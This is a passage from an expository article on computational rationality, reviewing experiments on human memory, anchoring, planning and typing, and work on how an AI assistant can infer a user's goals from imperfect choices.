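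Liu and Halpern recruited 94 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each played the poacher in two games of 100 rounds against an automaton ranger with room for 100 visits in its memory. Participants earned $1 plus 10 cents per point. Liu and Halpern looked at the last 25 rounds of each game, when players had had time to learn. Some players chose at random or stuck to one site, perhaps to finish quickly. Most matched probabilities. Others seemed to plan around a ranger who matched probabilities. An automaton with two memories came closest to the probability matchers, and one with ten memories came closest to the more strategic players.

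The automaton that resembled the probability matchers also gave extra weight to being caught, by storing each capture twice. This makes the poacher overestimate how often the ranger visits the site where it was caught, but in simulations with the four sites above, it raised the poacher's average payoff from 0.098 to 0.165 per round. Storing each capture five times raised it to 0.205. Each simulation ran for 1,000 rounds, and both players had room in memory for 1,000 visits.

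The extra weight helped because the ranger was also learning. She went wherever the poacher's past visits made a capture look most valuable, and her long memory meant she changed her mind slowly. She was likely to return to a site where she had caught the poacher, so he benefited from avoiding it. All eight poacher strategies that Liu and Halpern compared did about equally well against a ranger who visited the sites at fixed frequencies.

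The gain is also only relative to other simple rules. A poacher with unlimited memory who knew the ranger's rule could predict nearly all of her visits. He could then go to the richest site she left unguarded, which would be worth at least 0.6 points per round.

The automata fit people's round-to-round choices much less well. The table shows how often people and the automata returned to the site they had just visited.

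| Poacher | After being caught | After finding nothing | After catching a rhino |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 38% | 49% |
| Two memories, extra weight on captures | 0% | 74% | 87% |
| Ten memories, no extra weight | 43% | 85% | 92% |

People and automata were both more likely to return after a success than after being caught. But people returned after a success only 49% of the time, while every automaton did so at least 87% of the time. An assistant that used one of these automata as its user model would get the user's overall habits roughly right but greatly overestimate the chance that the user would repeat a successful choice.

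### Estimates that stop short

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an exact figure. People's estimates leaned towards the number on the wheel, although it had nothing to do with the question. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from such a number, called the anchor, and adjust away from it, but usually not far enough.

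Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths and their colleagues argue that it can be sensible to stop adjusting an estimate early. In their model, which *Pause before action* applies to a visual task, a person considers a series of small changes to an estimate and is more likely to accept a change if the new value is more plausible. Each step takes time, and later steps achieve less. Suppose each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the right answer. The first ten steps then close 65% of the gap, while the next ten take just as long but close only another 23% of the original gap. People should therefore adjust less when their time is more valuable, and more when errors are more serious.

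Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this with a task about buses. Thirty people saw ten past departure times and then predicted when a commuter's bus would leave, given when he had reached the stop. They could earn up to 100 points per prediction. Depending on the round, they lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 points for every unit of error, both, or neither. Another 60 people did a version in which they first said whether the commuter would leave before or after a stated time, which served as the anchor. The researchers excluded 23 people across the two experiments, nearly all for misunderstanding the task.

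If a person starts from an anchor *a* and covers a share β of the distance to the correct value *x*, the estimate is

$$\hat{x} = a + \beta(x-a) = (1-\beta)\,a + \beta x$$

A straight line through the estimates therefore has slope β, and its height reveals the anchor even when nobody has supplied one. On average, people covered these shares of the distance:

| Penalty | Own starting guess | Supplied anchor |
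|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Errors and time | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted their estimates more when errors were heavily penalized and less when taking time was. The supplied anchors also affected their predictions of a delay, which averaged 10 minutes after a low anchor and 12 minutes after a high one.

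The percentages need care because nobody could know exactly when a bus would leave. Even a perfect forecaster would have predicted something near the average for the circumstances, so the forecasts would have varied less than the actual departures, and the method would have counted this as too little adjustment. The differences between conditions are better evidence, since the buses were on average equally unpredictable in all of them. Even so, someone penalized for time but not for errors does best by clicking anywhere at once, which requires no anchor or gradual adjustment. Lieder and colleagues also point out that they tried only two levels of each penalty. People may adjust by degrees, as the model predicts, or simply switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

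If adjustment takes effort, people should also adjust less when they are worn out, but the evidence is mixed. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an earlier experiment in which mentally depleted participants adjusted less, but reports no increase in anchoring among people woken by researchers during the night.

### Watching people plan

In the poacher and bus experiments, the researchers saw people's choices but had to guess at the thinking behind them. *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) uses a task that makes some of the thinking visible. Participants guide a cartoon spider through a web in three moves. Each of the web's 16 circles hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Clicking on a circle reveals its value but takes three seconds. There are only eight routes but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks, so researchers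 can learn much more about a person's planning from the clicks than from the final route.

A good planner clicks only when the information is worth the delay. Suppose the leading route is certain to earn 5 points, and the only other route has 0 points so far, with one circle still hidden. If that circle holds +10, the planner will switch and gain 5 points. None of the other three values would improve the choice. The click is therefore worth 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 points on average, and the planner should make it only if it would lose less than that by waiting three seconds. If the leading route were ahead by 10 points or more, the click would be worth nothing.

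In the full task, the value of one click also depends on which clicks might follow. Callaway and colleagues calculated the best strategy for each possible cost of clicking. They compared it with 48 rules of thumb, which combined three orders of search with various shortcuts, such as Simon's satisficing. They fitted every model to each participant separately and tested it on trials left out of the fitting.

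The 95 participants in the first experiment earned on average only 0.92 points less per trial than the best possible strategy with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. Like the optimal strategy, they tended to explore the most promising route, doing so 81.5% of the time. However, they paid too little attention to how far ahead the leading route was when deciding whether to stop clicking. The optimal model best described 45 participants, while a simpler rule of always exploring the most promising route best described 41.

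That rule is nearly optimal in this web, so the participants might have been following it out of habit. Callaway and colleagues therefore moved the large gains and losses. When these were at the start of each route, people checked the start of several routes. When they were at the end, people followed one route all the way before trying another. Each strategy is close to the best for its own web and clearly worse in the others. A fixed habit cannot explain why people switched, so this is stronger evidence for computational rationality than a close fit in a single task.

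The model also failed to predict some choices in a third experiment, where participants could click on circles in any order. They sensibly began with the final circles when the large values were there. But when values were similar everywhere, 92.4% of their clicks followed the order in which the spider would travel, compared with 75.5% for the optimal strategy. The model's predictions improved when the researchers added a preference for thinking forwards.

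They then tried the revised model on a different task. The participants acted as travel agents and looked for a cheap route across an island, typing in the names of cities to see their hotel prices. The model with the forward preference again predicted people best. Without that preference, the model did worse than a simple rule of checking nearby cities first. People broke the forward order in 7.2% of their searches, more often when there was more to gain.

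Across the four experiments, the optimal model predicted people's behaviour better than the rules of thumb did in seven of eight environments. Participants didn't have to remember the values they uncovered, so Callaway and colleagues conclude only that people can plan almost optimally in simple tasks that put no load on memory. They also cannot yet explain how people find such good strategies so quickly, so the objection that optimisation is intractable remains unanswered.

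### Typing and crossing the road

Antti Oulasvirta, Jussi Jokinen, Andrew Howes, Gustav Markkula and their colleagues have extended the approach to everyday tasks. As in the menu-search example, a simulated person with human-like limits practises a task many times and learns to do whatever earns the most reward, a method called reinforcement learning.

*Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* (2026) applies this method to phone keyboards that suggest words. The simulated typist keeps track of the text in a limited working memory. Its finger makes fewer errors while its eyes are on the keyboard, but then it cannot read the suggestions. Checking them takes time, and they may not include the right word. The typist has to learn when checking is worthwhile, which can depend on how fast its finger moves. The modellers took the range of finger speeds from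 data on real people. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025) presents another typing model, which focuses on mistakes.

A limit on vision explains an apparent bias in how people cross roads. Pedestrians should decide whether to cross in front of a car based on how soon it will arrive, yet they also react to its speed, even when the arrival time is the same. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations*, found that a simulated pedestrian with imperfect vision learned to do this too. A car that will arrive in four seconds is 33 metres away at 30 kilometres per hour and 67 metres away at 60. A pedestrian with imperfect eyesight gets different information from these two cars and may reasonably treat them differently. The model can also represent differences between people, because the simulated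 pedestrian learns a suitable way of crossing for each quality of eyesight.

A later model, in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024), reproduces four effects. A car's arrival time and speed both influence whether pedestrians accept a gap in traffic. When a car is giving way, its speed and stopping distance influence when they step out. Earlier models reproduced fewer of these effects. Researchers knew about all four before they built the model, and predicting an effect that nobody had yet observed would be a harder test. They also had to assume how much a pedestrian values getting across.

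### Prediction without a theory of limits

A model can also predict people's choices without any account of their cognitive limits. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. The dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments written out as text and contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Given the instructions and everything a participant has seen and done so far, Centaur predicts the participant's next choice.

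The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.56 for established cognitive models. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64% and 57%. Centaur scored better in all but one of the experiments that had a cognitive model for comparison.

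Centaur also did well on some unfamiliar tasks. Its training data included an experiment about spaceships looking for treasure, and it predicted people's choices well when the same problem involved magic carpets. It still outperformed the cognitive model in a game with three slot machines, although the most similar games in its training data had two. The cognitive model did little better than guessing in that game, but it was at a disadvantage because the researchers had fitted it to the two-machine game and used one set of parameters for everybody.

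This comparison doesn't directly test computational rationality, since many of the rival models aren't based on the best use of limited resources. But it does show that existing theories leave much predictable behaviour unexplained. Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to refine a new rule for one experiment, in which people chose between two products rated by four experts. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had generated the original rule, that people pick the product with more good ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule got wrong. In these, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighed the number of good ratings and the experts' reliability together fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did, and a reader could understand it.

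Critics doubt that we can learn much about human minds from Centaur. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, and his colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that it lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a 2025 *Science* news story, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in their memory test, whereas people commonly remember about seven. In a reaction-time test, they could get it to respond in one millisecond.

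Other critics suspect that Centaur relies on patterns in people's choices and makes little use of the task description. Xie and Zhu (2025) raised this possibility in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. Liu and Ding (2025) tested it in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using four experiments. They first replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. A model that followed this order would have predicted people's choices badly, but Centaur still predicted them better than the cognitive models did in all four experiments. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the previous choices, Centaur still did better than the cognitive models in two. Its predictions were more accurate with the original text, however, so it was making some use of the task description.

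Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined this more closely with fourteen smaller models that they trained on the same data. They kept the participants' choices but replaced details of what participants saw and what results they got with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and pushed their predictions below chance. The models therefore needed more than past choices to predict well, which counts against the simplest version of the shortcut criticism.

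The same study found that this kind of success may not carry over to new experiments. On familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur. On eighteen new experiments, model size made a large difference, and only three of the fourteen models did better than a 14-billion-parameter language model that had not been trained on the psychology data. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable in experiments like those in the training data, but do not regard the models as theories of how people think.

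Two more papers question whether predictions alone could amount to such a theory. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur always does the same task, finishing stories about people in experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that a system can match people's answers without sharing the processes that produced them. An assistant that only imitates its user may not need those processes. But an assistant that compensates for its user's limits has to identify which limit caused a mistake, and a prediction of the user's next choice doesn't include that information.

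*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) adds that a real theory of cognition rules out some patterns of behavior. For example, no serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall over time, but Centaur could learn this pattern if it were in the data. The paper also says that "bounded rationality" is meaningful only if the theorist specifies the bounds.

### Can a theorist find a limit to explain anything?

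Critics can use this last point against computational rationality. Suppose the players in the poacher game had kept returning to sites where the ranger had just caught them. A theorist could have proposed that the players forget unpleasant events and shown that returning was the best strategy for people with such a memory.

Researchers cannot falsify the general framework, but they can test a model with particular limits by measuring those limits separately, or by keeping them fixed and predicting what people will do in a new task. Some experiments meet this standard much better than others.

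The poacher study does not meet this standard. Liu and Halpern chose memory lengths of two and ten visits because these fit the behavior of groups of players, and they did not measure anyone's memory. They could have tested each player's memory beforehand and checked whether forgetful players matched probabilities more closely. The anchoring experiments come closer, because the researchers set the penalties themselves and predicted the direction of each change. The planning study first added a preference to repair a poor fit, which critics object to, but the same preference then improved predictions in the travel task. The typing model used finger speeds from separate data.

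A limit is also more believable if it explains several biases at once. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* models a learner who updates a belief by drawing mental samples and stops after only a few. The model predicts that learners who start from their own previous prediction will tend to repeat it, and that learners who are given a starting point by someone else will anchor on it. Both predictions use the same assumption about sampling, so a theorist has less freedom to adjust it after seeing the results.

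A plausible cognitive limit may turn out not to exist. Earlier studies of perception had suggested that people make decisions using only a crude summary of what they see, perhaps because the brain cannot pass on more. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) proposes instead that a crude summary was good enough for those tasks. In its first experiment, simple and complex models fitted people's decisions about equally well. When the researchers changed the task so that simple strategies worked less well, they found clear evidence that people were using richer information. The earlier results probably reflected a sensible way to save effort rather than a limit on ability.

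Measuring a limit directly may not settle the matter either, because most memory tests ask people to remember as much as they can, while in everyday life people usually decide for themselves how much to remember. *Regulating Memory Use* (2026) notes that researchers know relatively little about how differences in memory capacity affect behaviour in natural tasks. A poacher who acts on two remembered visits may be unable to remember more, or may not think it worth the effort. A written list of the ranger's visits could help a poacher who forgets them, but it would do little for one who has decided to ignore them.

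## Theory: what choices can reveal about goals

A poacher who forgets the ranger's visits and one who ignores them on purpose may make the same choices, so their choices alone may not reveal what each one wants. An assistant faces this problem whenever it tries to learn what a user wants, because the user's actions also depend on memory, planning and luck.

In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) distinguish forward models, which predict a person's actions from their goals and beliefs, from inverse models, which infer the goals and beliefs from the actions. Reward inference needs an inverse model, and researchers usually build one by finding the goals that would make the observed actions most likely under a forward model. An error in the forward model can therefore cause an error about what the person wants.

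### The Boltzmann model

The simplest forward model assumes that people always choose the option they value most. It fails as soon as someone makes a mistake, so most researchers use the Boltzmann model, in which mistakes happen but costly ones are rare:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta R(a')}}$$

*R*(*a*) is the reward, or how much the person values option *a*. β measures how reliably the person picks better options, so a high β means few mistakes.

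Suppose an assistant orders lunch for a user who has chosen for herself until now. When curry and soup cost the same, she chose curry eight times out of ten. With two options, the model says that the odds of curry over soup, here 4 to 1, equal *e* raised to the power β times the difference in value. The difference is therefore ln 4 ÷ β, or 1.39 ÷ β. If the assistant measures value in euros, its conclusion depends heavily on the β it assumes:

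| Assumed β | Chance of picking an option worth €1 less | Inferred extra value of curry |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | €0.35 |
| 1 | 27% | €1.39 |
| 0.25 | 44% | €5.55 |

Now suppose the price of curry rises by €3. An assistant that assumes β = 1 switches to soup, while one that assumes β = 0.25 keeps ordering curry, although both have seen the same ten lunches. Seeing the user's choices at several prices would show which value is right. If the price rose by €1.39 instead, a user with β = 1 would choose curry half the time, and a user with β = 0.25 would choose it about 74% of the time.

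This works only if her mistakes are random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) argues that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, and proposes inferring their preferences, beliefs and biases together. Suppose the user walks to a bakery every Monday because she keeps forgetting that it is closed that day. If each walk is an independent mistake with a 27% chance, the probability of ten in a row is about two in a million. An assistant using the Boltzmann model would be more likely to conclude that she enjoys the walk.

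### One record, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without assuming anything about the mistakes people make. They model a person as two parts. The reward function *R* gives the value of each action in each situation, and the planner *p*, which includes all the person's skills and biases, turns a reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*), which specifies what the person does in every situation. They assume the observer knows the whole policy in advance, so any failure to infer *R* cannot be due to a lack of data.

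The man who searched his coat, then the car, then the sofa probably wants his phone and has forgotten where he put it. But at least three other readings fit his behaviour perfectly:

| Reading | Value of the action he takes | Value of any other action | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with a goal | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest value |
| Acting against the reverse goal | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest value |
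| No goal | 0 | 0 | Ignores value and produces this behaviour |

In the first reading, he wants to search the coat, the car and the sofa just for the sake of searching, and does so flawlessly. In the second, he hates each search more than anything else he could be doing and always does what he hates most. In the third, he wants nothing. All three readings predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching him for longer cannot show which is right. Any goal fits his behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the goal.

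Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing theorem to show how bad this could be for an assistant. An assistant's shortfall on a goal is the gap between its result and the best possible result. Whatever the assistant does, its shortfall on some possible goal is at least half the largest shortfall that any assistant could have on any goal.

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the policy, so no reading can be much shorter than the policy. The three strange readings add only a line or two of code to the policy, so they are about as short as a reading can be.

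The sensible reading probably needs more code, because it has to separate the man's goals from his biases and say how strong each bias is. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann note that anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, so a full account would need numbers for both. They argue that the sensible reading needs more code but don't prove it. They do show that one can put a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner in the sensible reading. The man then wants to avoid his phone and is as bad at avoiding it as he was good at looking for it. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length, so preferring simpler programs isn't enough even to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

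A different programming language might make the sensible reading the shortest, but choosing that language would require already knowing which reading is sensible.

People constantly infer one another's goals and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that did not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. Asking the man what he is looking for doesn't remove the need for them. His answer is also behaviour, and to believe it, an assistant must assume that people usually know what they want and say so.

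### What an assumption about limits adds

Computational rationality offers one such assumption, that people pursue their own goals as well as they can within certain cognitive limits. This rules out the reading in which a man always does what he hates, since almost any other program his brain could run would suit him better. It does not rule out the other two strange readings. If he values each search for its own sake, he is already doing as well as possible, and if he wants nothing, every program is equally good for him.

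An assistant also needs a list of plausible goals, such as finding the phone or going for a drive, and separate evidence about the man's memory to rule out these readings. If he loses track of his keys and glasses too, a forgotten phone explains his trip to the car better than a wish to sit in it. The assistant can also use this memory limit to predict where he will look for his wallet. Ho and Griffiths favour resource-rational models because such models carry over to new situations in this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also suggests resource rationality as an inductive bias, an assumption that favours some explanations of behaviour before any data are seen.

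Armstrong and Mindermann accept that computational rationality could in theory be used to identify which planners are likely, but think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's goals, which they are not. This is a serious problem for a theory in which evolution produced the program, but it matters less for habits people learn while pursuing their own goals, such as a typist's habit of glancing at suggested words.

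### Inferring how far ahead a person plans

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) turns the assumption about limits into a working method. In its opening example, an agent in a maze goes to a blue star when that is the only star, but to an orange star when both are available. When the walls make the route to the orange star harder to find but not longer, the agent goes to the blue one. The Boltzmann model cannot explain this switch, because it makes the probability of a choice depend only on what the choice is worth, and the orange star is worth as much as before. A limit on how far ahead the agent can search does explain it.

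In their method, an agent has a budget *b*, the number of steps it can spend thinking before it acts. The budget can vary from one decision to the next, so the probability of an action *a* in situation *s* is an average over budgets:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_b P(b)\,\pi(a\mid s;\,R,\,b)$$

The computer looks for the rewards *R* and budget probabilities *P*(*b*) that make the observed actions most likely. Trying every budget doesn't have to be slow, because many search methods improve their answer one step at a time. A 20-step search produces the answers for 1 to 19 steps along the way.

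Jacob and colleagues first tried this on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each worth a different amount. Five agents could look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves. The Boltzmann model predicted 20% and showed no significant differences between the agents. These were ideal conditions, because the agents planned the way the method assumed. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came from the inferred values of the exits, which an assistant would most need to get right.

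They then used nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three. If two of the three are purplish, calling the target "purple" may not be enough, and a thoughtful speaker might say "blue". The budget here is the number of steps of reasoning about what the other player will understand. By this method, the weakest pairs seemed to use words literally, while stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about their partner. But the method was only about as accurate as the Boltzmann version at working out which colour a speaker meant. When the researchers grouped players by skill, it was right 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the Boltzmann version, and when they grouped rounds by difficulty, it did slightly worse.

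The method inferred larger budgets for chess players when they were stronger, faced stronger opponents or had more time per move, as expected. It predicted about 44.2% of their moves, compared with 42.1% for a network that imitated players without any search and 43.8% for the best competing method with search. These results support the idea that the budget measures something real about a player's thinking. But they provide little evidence about reward inference, because the researchers already knew that the players wanted to win.

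### Telling a slip from a bad plan

Planning too few steps ahead is only one source of error. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models people who may also confuse one goal with another or carry out a good plan clumsily. Someone who steps out of the house and immediately turns back for her keys may have taken a step by accident. If she turns back only at the bus stop, she probably forgot to plan for the keys.

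In the first experiment, participants watched an agent collect keys to reach one of three coloured gems. In one video, the agent used its only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, without first collecting the other keys it needed, and got stuck. Participants could see that it would never reach the red gem, but as soon as it opened the door, they judged that the red gem was its goal. The new model made the same inference. The Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, which the agent could still reach without a key. Across all 16 videos, the new model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

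In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. When it spelled "paer", people and the new model both inferred that the word was "pear". The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, since it needed fewer moves from there. The new model's overall correlation was 0.86, but models that allowed only for clumsy actions did slightly better on the gem videos that contained such actions. In the block videos, the Boltzmann model also did well when the agent planned badly, probably because the agent corrected its mistakes within a move or two.

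Both experiments measured agreement with human observers, who can themselves be wrong about other people's goals. The experiments were small, with 18 participants in the first analysis and 27 in the second. Still, they show that a fairly simple account of mistakes can reproduce the judgement that someone can want a thing and ruin their own chance of getting it, a judgement people make easily.

### When the model of the person is wrong

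No user model will be exactly right, so an assistant needs to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for several standard models, assuming unlimited data. The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error than a model that assumes perfect choices, which tolerates none. If an assistant only needs to know the best course of action, the Boltzmann model gives the right answer for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other. The woman at the closed bakery doesn't meet this condition, because on Mondays she usually takes the wrong action.

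A wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann model that still lets the assistant rank every course of action correctly. In the lunch example, a wrong β stretches or shrinks every difference in value by the same factor, so curry still ranks above soup. The wrong β became a problem when the assistant compared the inferred values with a price it knew from elsewhere.

Under any of the standard models, a wrong assumption about how much a person discounts later rewards can lead to the wrong inferred goal. Suppose a hungry user eats crisps instead of cooking a meal she would enjoy far more in an hour. An assistant that assumes she cares as much about the next hour as about the next minute will infer that she prefers crisps. A wrong assumption about the effects of her actions can cause similar errors. But Skalse and Abate counted an inferred goal as correct only if exactly the same behaviour would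 be best under it as under the true goal. They expect that small errors in the assumptions would usually lead to an inferred goal similar to the true one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how small errors in an assistant's model of a person affect the goals it infers. In their first result, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose goals the assistant gets badly wrong. This is possible when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the precise actions the assistant happened to see, so such a case is unlikely to occur naturally.

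Their second result is more encouraging. If θ\* stands for the numbers that describe the person's true goals and θ̃ for the assistant's estimate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

*D* is the relative entropy between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person meets. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error about goals. The constant *c* measures how sharply the evidence distinguishes one goal from another, so the guarantee is weak if people with different goals behave almost alike. The result also assumes, roughly, that if raising the value of an outcome makes an action less attractive, raising it further does not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple navigation problem can violate this assumption.

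The guarantee is also weaker for people who plan far ahead. If each step into the future multiplies a reward's value by γ, and the assumed γ is close to the true one, the bound on *D* contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². This factor is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99.

Ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them, then tried to infer the pad's position from the program's behaviour. The estimate improved steadily as the researchers replaced the assumption of near-perfect flying with a more accurate model of the players. This test is a modest check on the theory because the goal was a single number.

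### Why mistakes can help

If the user in the lunch example were perfectly rational and had ordered curry all ten times, the assistant couldn't tell whether curry was worth ten cents more to her than soup or ten euros more. In the example she occasionally orders soup, which reveals how strongly she prefers curry, provided that the assistant knows how often she makes mistakes.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved that a noisy chooser can reveal everything about a goal when a perfectly rational one reveals nothing. They also simulated systematic biases in small artificial worlds, including optimism, short-sightedness and the belief that one controls random events. With enough data, every type of irrationality they tested revealed more about the goal at some strength than perfect rationality did, except a bias in how people value gains and losses.

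In one simulation, a driver had to merge between other cars, and the observer had to work out which of four sets of goals the driver was pursuing. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the goals were, so the observer typically gave the true set a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and the typical probability rose to 50%.

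This advantage depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased agents as Boltzmann choosers, the inferred goals could be worse than the initial guesses. For example, an agent that walks to a small nearby reward because it cannot see a larger one behind it seems to like the small reward nearly as much as the larger one. In many cases, however, knowing the type of bias was enough, without knowing its strength. Even mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another gave better results than assuming random mistakes. Chan and colleagues deliberately used only simulated people, because nobody can look up a real person's true goals to check the answer.

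### What language models assume about people

An assistant built on a large language model may have no explicit user model, but it still makes assumptions about how people choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always picking the gamble with the higher average payout, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of only 0.61 with those actual choices, and they matched them better when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose.

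Some of the gap may reflect goals, since people who dislike risk can reasonably turn down the higher average payout. An assistant that expects everyone to maximise the average could misread them. If a user takes a certain £50 over an even chance of £110, which averages £55, the assistant might look for some other reason the user prefers the £50 and miss the dislike of risk.

Liu and colleagues also gave the models choices that someone had made and asked what that person preferred. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. However, psychologists have found that people also expect others to be more rational than they really are. An assistant may therefore misjudge a user in the same way the user's friends would, and the friends would not notice the mistake.

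These models are now old, and research from 2026 has mostly examined the choices models make themselves. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) gave twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a choice between a standard and a premium product. Like people, every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase was described as a treat or in similar terms. In people, such descriptions should reduce attention to price and increase attention to quality. Only 26% of the testable combinations of model and description showed both changes.

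Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, report that larger and more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review, also places models between human biases and economic rationality. These findings don't establish whether newer models still overestimate other people's rationality, because a model could have human biases and fail to expect them in its user, just as people do.

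Inferring goals from behaviour is also hard when the chooser is a machine. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates models' preferences and errors from their answers to questions, then uses these estimates to predict their choices in the last round of several games. In every game, all the models earned more for themselves than predicted.

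### Effort or dislike

Even with a good model of cognitive limits, two explanations can fit the same choices. With β = 1, the commuter whose default was to take the old road 90% of the time took the new road on only 23% of trips, although it was better by one unit of utility. Suppose a second commuter has the same β and no habit, but likes the old road more by 1.2 units. The Boltzmann model predicts that she will also take the new road on 23% of trips.

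The match is exact for a suitable preference, because the formula for the first commuter multiplies a default probability *p*₀ by *e* to the power β*U*, and

$$p_0\,e^{\beta U}=e^{\beta\left(U+\frac{1}{\beta}\log p_0\right)}$$

A strong default therefore has the same effect on choices as liking an option more. An assistant with only a record of their trips cannot tell the two commuters apart. It should still treat them differently, because the first would be glad if it chose the new road for her and the second would be annoyed.

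To tell them apart, the assistant has to change how hard thinking is while keeping the roads the same, as the harder maze did with the orange star. If both commuters have more time to decide, so that β rises to 3, the first takes the new road on 69% of trips and the second on only 3%. But ordinary records seldom contain such a clean comparison. A commuter with more time in the morning may also be in less of a hurry, and may like the old road better for that reason.

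## Arguments for and against an assistant that copies its user

An assistant that cannot tell the two commuters apart could copy them both and take the old road on 77% of trips. The commuter with the habit would then lose an average of 0.77 units of utility per trip, compared with taking the new road every day. The one who likes the old road would lose 0.28 units, because the assistant would also copy the occasional trips when she takes the new road by mistake. Copying would still be better for her than always taking the new road, which would lose her 1.2 units per trip.

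### The limits belong to the user

One argument against imitation follows almost directly from the idea of bounded optimality.

1. The assistant can run every program the user can run, at no greater cost.
2. It pursues the user's goal in the same environment.
3. Therefore the best program the assistant can run serves that goal at least as well as the best program the user can run.

Let *Q*<sub>U</sub> and *Q*<sub>A</sub> be the programs that the user and the assistant can run, and let *V*<sub>U</sub>(*q*) and *V*<sub>A</sub>(*q*) be the expected utility when each of them runs program *q*. Then

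$$\max_{q\in Q_A}V_A(q)\;\ge\;\max_{q\in Q_U}V_A(q)\;\ge\;\max_{q\in Q_U}V_U(q)$$

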